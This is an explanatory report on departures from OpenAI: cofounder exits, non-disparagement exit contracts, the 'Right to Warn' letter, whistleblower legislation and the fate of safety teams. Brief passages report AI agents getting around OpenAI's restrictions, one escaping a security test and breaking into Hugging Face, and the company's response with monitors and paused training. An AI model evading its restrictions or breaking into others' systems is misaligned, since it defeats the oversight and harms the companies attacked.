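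Zaremba has left OpenAI the company but now works for the OpenAI Foundation. In April 2026, The Next Web correctly counted Altman and Brockman as the only cofounders still at the company. Zaremba had just become the Foundation's head of AI resilience, a move its chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. His programme covers AI's effects on children, defences against biological threats, and the safety of AI models, including independent testing. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* that he was using a memoir of the campaign against smallpox as a guidebook. By mid-2026 he was writing for the Foundation that resilience was "the work of our generation" (Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*). His move is poor evidence that he had given up on OpenAI's mission, since the Foundation is the charity that is supposed to protect it.

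### Sutskever's memo and his farewell

Sutskever had more power to object than anyone else who left. As a director, he voted to remove Altman in November 2023 after considering it for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever confirms under oath in October 2025 that he wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever thought the right response was "termination". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear". He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

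Yet in his farewell message of May 2024, Sutskever expressed confidence in OpenAI's leaders, including Altman and Brockman. He may have changed his mind or been polite. He had backed Altman's return in November 2023, but he later said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, which did not require him to trust Altman again. At the trial in May 2026, he testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

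He had also come to fault the board's process, which he called "rushed" and blamed on the directors' inexperience. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, and he had not checked some of her secondhand claims with the people involved. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". So he may have left with a real grievance against Altman but less confidence in part of his own case.

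CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* quotes the reason Sutskever gave in the deposition for leaving: "I had a big new vision". He founded Safe Superintelligence, whose stated purpose reminded Siegler of OpenAI's original purpose. That suggests he wanted something OpenAI no longer offered, but he has not said so.

Sutskever's departure was therefore not a protest resignation. He tried to change the company from within, which Hirschman calls voice, at the highest level available to him, and left about six months after that failed. His exit put little public pressure on the company because he kept his criticisms private. Most of them became public only through the lawsuit, about a year and a half after he left. His case is a good reason to distrust friendly farewells as evidence that someone was content, though a person with a known grievance may still have left for another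 reason.

### Schulman's denial

Schulman was head of alignment science when he resigned in August 2024, and OpenAI had named him to its new safety committee only that summer, according to NBC DFW. He was the second head of alignment the company had lost in three months, so many people suspected another resignation in protest.

Schulman rejected that explanation. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, quotes him as saying that he wanted to deepen his focus on alignment and return to "hands-on technical work". He added that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area".

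Schulman's denial that he left over a lack of support is hard to reconcile with Jan Leike's complaint in May that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI may have provided more support after Leike left, or the two men may have had different standards. Leike's complaint was more specific, but Schulman could have left politely without mentioning support, so his denial deserves more weight than silence would.

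Schulman left Anthropic after about five months. In a note reproduced in *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*, he praised his colleagues there and said he had found another opportunity "extremely compelling". He joined Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, and was its chief scientist by March 2026, according to The Official Board's *John Schulman*. Both moves are more consistent with a search for hands-on work than with leaving over OpenAI's safety practices.

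Schulman's case also affects one of the figures that critics use most, Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left. The estimate included Schulman, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low*, so at least one person in that count had publicly rejected the obvious explanation for his departure.

### The executive exits of 2026

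Two years later, most of the prominent departures were on the business side. Business Insider counted 13 senior exits in 2026 by 21 August, and Chris Malone, the head of data centres, was the 14th, TechRadar reported.

Some of the departures were due to illness. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Fidji Simo went on medical leave before giving up the company's second-ranking job, and the chief marketing officer also left on medical leave.

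Others had lost much of their role before they left. Brad Lightcap joined in 2018, became chief operating officer in 2022 and helped build the commercial business. OpenAI moved him to special projects in April 2026, and in August he announced that he was leaving to "start something new". According to Open Magazine's *Meet Brad Lightcap*, the company did not expect his departure to affect its operations much. Malone had reported directly to Brockman, but a reorganisation placed him under a vice-president and divided his duties. OpenAI was also reportedly reviving plans to lease entire data centres instead of building them. Malone gave no reason for leaving, but 24matins' *OpenAI secoué par une vague de départs au sommet* (2026) observed that it is not very surprising for an executive to leave after being demoted several levels.

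Johannes Heidecke's departure was different because he was head of safety. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) placed it in a long series of safety departures and disbanded teams. Whatever Heidecke thought of it, the merger of safety and research is a good reason to examine what happened to the safety work.

OpenAI was also preparing to go public. In June it filed confidentially for a listing, and in August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. Parekh thought the exits looked like a routine effort to cut management layers and expensive salaries before a listing. Brockman took over product when Simo went on leave, and later took over most of the commercial operation. 凤凰网 also said that executives often change before a listing, but that the number of changes at OpenAI was rare even for Silicon Valley.

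Brockman answered that "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise". He has a point. The company also grew from about 770 employees during the 2023 board crisis to roughly 4,500 by July 2026, according to The Information, so it has many more senior people to lose.

None of these executives publicly objected to OpenAI's conduct, so ordinary turnover explains their exits well. The reorganisations are still relevant to the mission, because a critic could fairly cite the closure of OpenAI's exploratory projects as evidence of its priorities. The departures that followed add little to that evidence.

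### Did the founders leave because the mission broke?

Siegler made a good case that they did. The founders had joined a nonprofit that promised to ignore financial returns, and by 2024 OpenAI was a different kind of company. He was struck that four of the six cofounders who had stayed or come back had left within months of one another. He also acknowledged that they might be burned out, or might have become rich from large share sales.

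One of his four, Brockman, had gone on sabbatical. He wrote at the time, "The mission is far from complete; we still have a safe AGI to build," and he returned that November. The other three, Karpathy, Sutskever and Schulman, left within about six months. That is still a lot for a group of six, but only Sutskever is known to have had a serious quarrel with the leadership, and he complained mainly about Altman's honesty, not about making money.

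The dates also make it hard to argue that commerce drove most of the founders away. Six of the eleven left in OpenAI's first three years, when it was still purely a nonprofit, which is a loss of about 23% a year. Of the other five, two were still at the company eight years later, a loss of about 11% a year, or 6% if Zaremba counts as having stayed. The cofounders left faster before the commercial turn than after it. Young organisations often lose people quickly, and valuable shares gave the later group a reason to stay, so the slower rate does not prove that the mission was healthy.

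The founders left for Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and xAI, which are all for-profit companies. Some of them may have wanted a more careful business, but they were not trying to avoid business altogether.

### The missing base rate

Eleven is also an unusually large number of founders. Most were engineers and scientists whom an ordinary start-up might have called its first employees. If each had a 10% chance of leaving in any year, between three and four would remain after 11 years. At 15%, about two would. OpenAI has kept two, or three with Zaremba, so ordinary turnover could account for the departures. But nobody has established what turnover rate is normal for founders of an AI lab.

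Other AI companies have kept their founders and key staff at very different rates. Anthropic's seven cofounders were all still there after five years, a much better record than OpenAI's. Half of xAI's 12 founders had left within three years. Thinking Machines lost several key employees, including the cofounders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, within about a year of its launch. They went back to OpenAI, and *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) treated this as part of a fierce struggle for talent. All eight people who wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, have left Google's parent company, according to *Greg Brockman Brushes Off OpenAI Leadership Changes Amid Shake-Up* (Hunt, 2026). These examples do not give a sound base rate, because the companies differ in age, size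 and wealth, and people remember them partly because of who left or stayed.

Figures for ordinary staff are somewhat better. Sherwood News took the 702 names on the November 2023 employee letter supporting Altman and had a data firm check where those people worked. By September 2024, only 41 of them, about 6%, had left.

The people who signed were probably more loyal than those who did not, and public job profiles are often out of date. But most of the company signed the letter, and even if all of the roughly 70 employees who did not sign had also left, total departures would be about 14%. OpenAI did not have a general exodus in the year of its most famous safety resignations.

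At a rate of 6%, the safety staff would have lost about two people, but Kokotajlo counted roughly 14 departures. This gap is better evidence of a problem than the number of cofounders who have left.

The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff over two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. OpenAI's figure is equivalent to losing about 18% of staff a year, far more than Sherwood News found, perhaps because newer recruits leave sooner than the people who signed the letter. The estimates suggest that OpenAI keeps staff less well than its closest rivals, but they come from public job histories and do not separate people who left in protest from people who wanted more money.

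### Principles and share sales

A cynical explanation of protest resignations is that people act on their principles only once they can sell their shares. OpenAI is still private, so employees cannot sell on a stock exchange, but it occasionally arranges a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. Hunt reported that a $7 billion tender offer in August 2026 let employees sell part of their stakes, and that Lightcap left soon afterward.

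Selling shares can reduce the financial risk of criticising the company. Suppose an employee has $4 million in shares and thinks there is a 20% chance that speaking out will cost her all of them. The expected cost is $800,000. If she first sells $3 million worth, it falls to $200,000, even if her opinion of the company hasn't changed.

The timing of the 2026 resignations gives the cynics only limited support. Zoë Hitzig and Caitlin Kalinowski resigned in February and March, months before the August sale. Kalinowski had been at OpenAI for about 16 months. Her terms are not public, but on a standard four-year schedule she would have earned only a third of her initial shares and forfeited the rest before an upcoming listing. David Robinson's departure fits the cynics' view better. He had been there for three and a half years and published his essay about seven weeks after the sale was reported.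 It is not public whether he sold any shares.

OpenAI had also held sales in early 2024, late 2024 and October 2025. With sales that frequent, almost any resignation comes within a year of one, so the sequence alone proves very little.

The theory also does not easily explain why rich people speak at all. Someone who has cashed out can leave quietly and keep their friends, and most do. Lightcap, for example, criticised nobody. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, was complimentary when he left and gave his harshest account of Altman only under oath. If selling shares led people to speak out on principle, many should have protested after the August offer, but Robinson's is the only prominent protest so far.

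The cynics are right that someone who has already sold most of their shares gives up less by resigning, so that person's sacrifice deserves less weight. This is no reason to discount the person's argument. The truth of Robinson's claim that trial and error guarantees periodic failures doesn't depend on what he did with his shares.

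## Exit contracts and the freedom to criticise

Until May 2024, people who criticised OpenAI after leaving risked losing equity they had already earned, as well as their next chance to sell shares. In its exit papers, the company threatened to take back that equity unless they promised never to disparage it. OpenAI dropped this practice within a week of the first press report. No other change at the company can be traced as directly to people who left.

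### How the exit papers worked

Much of an OpenAI employee's pay came as units of equity that vested, or became the employee's own, over several years. OpenAI's equity documents required departing employees to sign a general release, a waiver of legal claims, within 60 days or lose their vested units. Technology workers usually think of vested equity as pay they have already earned.

On 17 May 2024, Vox revealed the terms of the release that OpenAI gave departing employees to sign, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. The release barred former employees, "for the rest of their lives, from criticizing their former employer". Admitting that the agreement existed was also a breach, and anyone who broke it could lose their equity.

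Companies that want silence from former employees normally pay for it, for example with severance, whereas OpenAI was offering people what they had already earned. In at least two cases, people had seven days to sign, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another representative warned one of the employee's colleagues that not signing "could impact your equity".

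One former employee turned down the first agreement and took legal advice. OpenAI then told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his units but might have been unable to sell them for years. OpenAI could have excluded him in this way and still truthfully claimed that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

Secrecy made the threat more effective. OpenAI later said it had never cancelled vested equity over a refusal to sign, but someone leaving in early 2024 had no good way to know this, because former colleagues who had signed could not discuss the agreement. As long as everyone signed, OpenAI also did not have to carry out the threat.

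### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit contract. He said his equity made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, according to The Decoder. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values the equity at nearly $2 million.

By taking that risk, Kokotajlo kept the right to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreements he had signed when he joined still applied. He could tell a reporter that he had lost trust in the company's leaders, but he could not necessarily describe the meetings or test results that had changed his mind.

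He probably kept the equity, since OpenAI promised that May not to cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed, but he could not have known in April that it would do so.

### From his refusal to the release of former staff

For about a month, few people outside OpenAI knew about the clause. Then Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left in the same week, and Vox published its first report on the exit papers that Friday. It quoted Kokotajlo by name.

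Sam Altman apologised on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and would not, and that the provision should never have been in any of its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Getahun reported both the apology and the denial in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. The apology made people's equity safer but did not release anyone from a promise not to criticise the company.

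On 22 May, Vox published some of the documents. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a post on the technology blog *Pixel Envy*, presents the two Vox reports and Altman's statement together. Altman had signed incorporation papers from April 2023 that gave the company sweeping power over former employees' equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that spelled out the 60-day threat, and Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement.

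Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that Altman had known after all. His signature does not prove it, because chief executives sign many papers without reading them closely. It is much harder to believe that nobody in senior management knew. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier.

That same day, OpenAI told employees it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clauses they had signed, unless the clause was mutual, meaning the company had also promised not to disparage them. It then wrote to former employees to confirm this. Outsiders could not easily check that everyone got the letter, because anyone still under an agreement might have been unable to say so.

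### How much credit the resignations deserve

Kokotajlo refused to sign in April, the first report appeared on 17 May, and OpenAI backed down in two steps over the next five days.

It is also unusually clear how the people who left helped bring about the change. Kokotajlo's refusal left him free to speak to Vox on the record, and other former employees supplied hundreds of pages of documents. Altman responded to the first report within a day. Sayidali and colleagues likewise attribute the company's retreat to media coverage.

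Altman's stated reason is more useful as evidence because it was awkward for him. He said he was "genuinely embarrassed" by a provision that he should have known about. Kwon's version is more flattering to OpenAI, because if staff had already spotted the problem in April, the company might have fixed it without press coverage. But OpenAI made no public change that month, and its representatives were still pressing people to sign that spring. Kwon's date is also close to Kokotajlo's refusal, which may have drawn the team's attention to the clause, though nobody has confirmed this.

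The main alternative explanations are legal risk and anger among current staff. A 2023 decision by the National Labor Relations Board had already cast doubt on severance agreements with clauses like these, but OpenAI kept using them for more than a year afterwards. Staff anger is more plausible. Vox's sources described a firestorm inside the company, and every employee with equity could expect to be given the same papers one day. But the anger they described followed the report, so the coverage probably worked partly by provoking it.

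People had been leaving OpenAI since 2019, but their resignations alone did not end the clause. Kokotajlo had to leave before he could refuse the papers, but his refusal made him useful to a reporter. He could have refused in the same way if he had been leaving for a better job.

The leaked documents seem to have had an effect beyond that of the first report. After that report, OpenAI promised only not to take back former employees' equity. On the day the documents came out, it released them from the non-disparagement clauses. Vox had already asked OpenAI for comment, so the company may have been preparing the release before then, and the documents may have hastened it more than caused it.

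By the standard set out earlier, press coverage backed by leaked documents was the main cause of the change. The people who left also contributed, because Vox would have had much less to report without them.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Less than two weeks later, on 4 June 2024, 13 people published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. Former employees Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler gave their names, while two other former employees and all four current ones stayed anonymous. The other two signatories were Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Ramana Kumar, who had left it. The eminent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

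The signatories argued that AI companies know a lot about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share what they know. Employees could disclose this information, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks involved nothing illegal.

The signatories asked companies not to use contracts or vested equity to punish criticism about risk. They also asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and to let staff raise concerns in public as long as trade secrets stayed protected. Their fourth and boldest request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. They accepted that employees should try an adequate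 anonymous process first, if one existed.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accompanying allegations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in The New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer noted that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. That is plausible, and it supports the signatories' point, because without more detail readers could not tell a well-founded warning from a weak one.

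Hilton gave OpenAI credit for dropping the non-disparagement clauses. He added that staff "may still fear other forms of retaliation", such as dismissal or a lawsuit, according to Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

One or more anonymous whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investor protection law. SEC rules forbid companies to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. In a letter to the SEC's chair dated 1 July 2024, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to tell the company about contact with regulators, as Nicodemus reported for Compliance Week.

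The complaint became public on 13 July. KKC, the whistleblowers' law firm, called the contracts illegal in its press release *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that company policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that OpenAI had already removed the non-disparagement terms, according to WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*.

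That answer did not settle the complaint. In 2015 the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR over a restrictive confidentiality statement, even though KBR had agreed to rewrite it and contact the people who had signed. The whistleblowers' lawyers cited that case and wanted the SEC to treat OpenAI the same way. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action against OpenAI since.

OpenAI withdrew the clauses in May, so a letter sent in July cannot explain the withdrawal. The complaint had more effect in Congress. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) described a letter that five senators sent Altman on 22 July. The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024) reported that in August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked about OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers, to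 judge "whether federal intervention may be necessary". They cited both the non-disparagement clauses and the employees' open letter.

### Which requests OpenAI has met

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its internal policy on raising concerns. It replaced that policy with a much longer one on 12 January 2026. The table compares the four requests with OpenAI's current policy (OpenAI, 2026) and its earlier promises.

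| Request in the 2024 letter | OpenAI's position | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No contracts against risk-related criticism, and no use of vested equity to punish it | Standard exit papers no longer contain the clause, and OpenAI has promised not to cancel vested equity; mutual clauses remain | Mostly |
| A verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | An anonymous hotline inside the company and freedom to report to authorities; no independent expert body | Partly |
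| Freedom to raise concerns publicly, with trade secrets protected | Protection for reports inside the company and to authorities; no general promise covering public criticism | Partly |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential risk information after other processes fail | No such exception; the policy lists media leaks of confidential information as misconduct | No |

The hotline, the Integrity Line, dates from April 2024, so the June letter cannot have caused it. OpenAI says it cannot identify anonymous users from the line's metadata, but outsiders have no obvious way to verify this. The compliance team runs the line and decides, with subject experts, whether a safety concern should reach senior managers or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The signatories had wanted a route to the board that did not depend on management and that also covered former employees. The policy includes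 former employees only in its appendix for the European Union.

A safety report does not lead to a formal investigation. The stated goal is to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information. If a researcher reports that a model is too dangerous to release, and the compliance team finds that the proper executives have seen her evidence and disagree with her, that goal has been met and she cannot appeal.

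The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations about the older policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the group judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them, and called it the most comprehensive policy at any leading AI company. The group also warned that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable beyond what the law already requires.

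OpenAI has changed its position least on confidential information. When it announced the policy, it cited national security as a reason to keep forbidding current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The rule has real consequences, since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, reportedly over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. There is a fair case for the rule, because a document that proves a model is dangerous might also help someone copy or misuse the model, and the employee who leaks it may be a poor judge of that risk. The signatories answered that companies could avoid such leaks by building a process that staff trust.

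The former employees probably had some influence on the 2024 policy. AIWI notes that OpenAI published it after the revelations about its exit contracts, though by then Congress was asking questions too. New law better explains the 2026 revision. In *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Drew connected it with whistleblower requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the group's recommendations.

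### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees of the companies that build the most powerful AI models when they report a breach of the act or a catastrophic danger. The protection covers only reports to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

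The threshold for danger is high. Sayidali and colleagues describe it as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An OpenAI employee who had realised in advance that an agent might escape a security test and break into Hugging Face, as one later did, could have shown that another company was at risk. But she would have struggled to show that the likely damage was near $1 billion, so a warning to the state attorney general might not have qualified unless OpenAI was also breaking the law.

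To be covered by the act, she would also have needed a job that made her responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. AIWI praised OpenAI for opening its own hotline to all staff, but found that the company's policy did not explicitly commit to several of the act's requirements, including the monthly updates and a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do these things in practice.

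Former OpenAI staff may have influenced SB 53. Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, in 2024 about his earlier AI bill, SB 1047. SB 53 also protects people who report dangers that are not yet illegal, which resembles what the open letter's signatories wanted. However, it contains nothing like the signatories' request on public disclosure, and no public document connects them with its whistleblower provisions.

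### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill on 15 May 2025. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025), and PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed it there in July 2026. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of that bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. As of early December 2026, neither the bill nor the amendment appears to have become law.

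The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security, even if the danger is not catastrophic. The employee in the Hugging Face example would have a much better claim under this standard. She would only need to show that her report was a contributing factor in how the company treated her.

Companies that fire a critic usually give another reason. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her objections played no part. She denied the accusation, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

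The bill would have given Kokotajlo only limited help. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill does not protect public disclosures, so it would not have covered an interview with Vox. It would stop a company from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but not from asking people to sign one. Its remedies include double back pay but do not explicitly mention equity, which was OpenAI's main means of pressure. The analysis comes from campaigners for a stronger bill, but the gaps they describe are in the bill's text.

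The evidence that OpenAI insiders shaped this bill is fairly good. Whistleblowers gave Grassley's office the letter to the SEC, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On 1 August 2024, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman, citing the complaint and the "Right to Warn" letter, and asked for copies of the revised contracts. He introduced his bill nine months later. He also told Altman that he had been warning about restrictive agreements for more than a decade, so he may not have needed much persuading. The anonymous complainants may have been current employees, so the people who resigned may not deserve all the credit.

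A draft federal bill could also suspend parts of California's SB 53, depending on its final wording. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte drafted the bill, which would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Whether Kalinowski could have spoken under the old terms

Caitlin Kalinowski joined OpenAI in November 2024, six months after it withdrew the non-disparagement clauses, so her exit papers presumably did not contain one. Under the old terms, she could have criticised the Pentagon announcement only by taking the same kind of risk as Kokotajlo. If she had signed such a clause, her May 2026 interview, in which she again criticised the speed of the decision, would probably have breached it. Her courtesy towards Altman and his team would not have protected her, because the clause, as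 Vox described it, covered any criticism.

Some people spoke out despite the old terms. Leike published his objections on the day of Vox's first report, before OpenAI had released anyone from those terms, although it is unclear what he had signed. Saunders left in February 2024 and explained himself at length only that summer, after the release. The delay is consistent with the clause having kept people quiet, but he may have had other reasons to wait. Kalinowski might also have taken the risk of speaking out under the old terms.

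Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would have given Kalinowski much protection. SB 53 probably would not have covered her because she ran hardware operations, and a rushed contract announcement is not a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. The federal bill protects reports to authorities and managers, but she addressed the public on X and LinkedIn. Her freedom to criticise OpenAI without risking her equity therefore depended mostly on the company's decision in May 2024.

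Confidentiality still limited what Kalinowski could reveal. She disclosed nothing about the Pentagon negotiations, perhaps because she knew nothing about them or was not free to discuss them.

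## Safety work after the resignations

OpenAI changed its exit contracts within days, but its safety work changed more slowly. After the resignations of 2024, the company closed teams and relaxed parts of its safety rules. In the second half of 2026, after its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, it put more computing power into monitoring, paused training twice and held back a new model. These steps were much closer to what Jan Leike and others had wanted.

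### How many safety researchers left in 2024

Most claims about the loss of safety staff in 2024 go back to Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that a group of about 30 had shrunk to about 16. He counted only people who worked on the long-term risks of AGI, not those who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products.

Most of the roughly 14 people who left have been named. Goldman named eight of them, including John Schulman, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. Leike, Ilya Sutskever and Kokotajlo himself bring the total to 11, if Kokotajlo included all three in his count of 30. The Decoder's count, which included two dismissals, was lower.

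In October 2024, Meyer (2024) repeated the estimate without its restriction to AGI, writing in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left. In its statement to Goldman, OpenAI defended its record but gave no number, and Kokotajlo's figures don't show how many of the 14 the company later replaced.

### The 20% pledge

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work over the next four years. The team was supposed to solve the main technical difficulties in that time.

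The pledge covered only computing power that OpenAI had already secured. If the company's total grew tenfold, the promised 20% would amount to 2% of the new total. OpenAI also did not say how it would spread the 20% over the four years, so it could have provided a quarter of it each year, or almost all of it in the fourth, and claimed to be on schedule either way.

In May 2024, soon after the team closed, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20%. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told the magazine that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. These sources were anonymous and may have had grievances, but their account fits Leike's public complaint about computing power.

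OpenAI had abolished the team that was meant to use the computing power, and it does not appear to have published figures showing that other alignment work received the remainder. But the promise covered four years, ending in July 2027, so nobody could show after ten months that the company had broken it.

OpenAI published a different 20% figure in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. A test that needs 1,000 chips would need about 200 more for the monitors. Monitoring takes much less than a fifth of OpenAI's total computing power, because the company requires it only for some of its training and testing.

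Even so, OpenAI has shifted resources toward safety. It also said it was moving safety and alignment work to its new, more secure systems first, while many other projects waited. Leike had wanted more resources for monitoring and security in particular. OpenAI has not said what share of its computing power now goes to safety as a whole, so outsiders cannot compare the new effort with the 2023 pledge.

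### What became of the three teams

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after creating it. Schulman took over the alignment research, then left for Anthropic that August. Some of the research continued on other teams, but its three most senior leaders had all left within three months.

OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage left. The team had advised on whether the company and the wider world were prepared for AGI. Its economic research went to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. Brundage wrote that the rest of the staff were "being distributed among other teams" but did not name those teams.

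Brundage's responsibilities had been shrinking for some time. Meyer described how OpenAI had hired senior policy staff with political and diplomatic experience, including Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, while Brundage's job narrowed to preparing for AGI. Such changes are common at fast-growing companies, but this one also moved AI policy work towards people whose jobs included representing OpenAI to governments. The economist Tom Cunningham later complained of a similar conflict in OpenAI's economic research.

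Mission Alignment, the third team, was smaller and less technical. OpenAI set it up under Joshua Achiam in September 2024, mainly to help staff and the public understand the company's mission, and dissolved it in February 2026. The company called this a routine reorganisation and moved the handful of members to other teams. Closing it probably reduced OpenAI's safety research only slightly, though the team's name makes it easy to mistake for a successor to Superalignment.

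### The case for spreading safety work

When OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, it said it was integrating the group's work more deeply into its research. In July 2026 it went further and put safety and research under one executive.

There is a good argument for having safety researchers work on training itself, where they can change what the model learns. A separate safety team may receive a model only after other people have made the important decisions about how to train it. Goldman noted that some of the best methods for controlling today's chatbots came from people who had been studying AGI safety, which suggests that AGI safety research and work on current models benefit from each other. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, which would be difficult for an isolated team.

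OpenAI also kept a senior safety post after Johannes Heidecke left. By September 2026, Saachi Jain was head of safety systems and publicly defending the decision to hold back a model.

Spreading safety work across the company may leave it without a clear owner. A separate team has a leader who can complain when it lacks computing power, as Leike did, and a budget that someone can compare with what the company promised. Once the team's members are dispersed, it is harder to tell whether they are still doing safety work.

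Events in 2026 gave this objection some support. In late May, an internal team noticed AI agents getting around OpenAI's restrictions, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on which teams must respond to such warnings and who can stop a training run or approve restarting it. A separate safety department might have missed the warning too, but the need for new rules suggests that authority had been unclear.

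### What changed in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, five months before Leike resigned, and made its main revision in April 2025. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; models acting autonomously | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Narrower on persuasion and nuclear weapons, more specific on self-improvement |
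| Releasing a model | Allowed if the risk left after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Allowed at the "High" level of capability if safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough | More room for judgement |
| Developing a model further | Forbidden if the remaining risk is "critical" | Requires safeguards during development at the "Critical" level | Roughly similar |
| Testing specially trained versions | Part of estimating the worst a model could do | Mainly for models that others will be able to download | Looser |
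| Conduct of rivals | No exception | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Looser |
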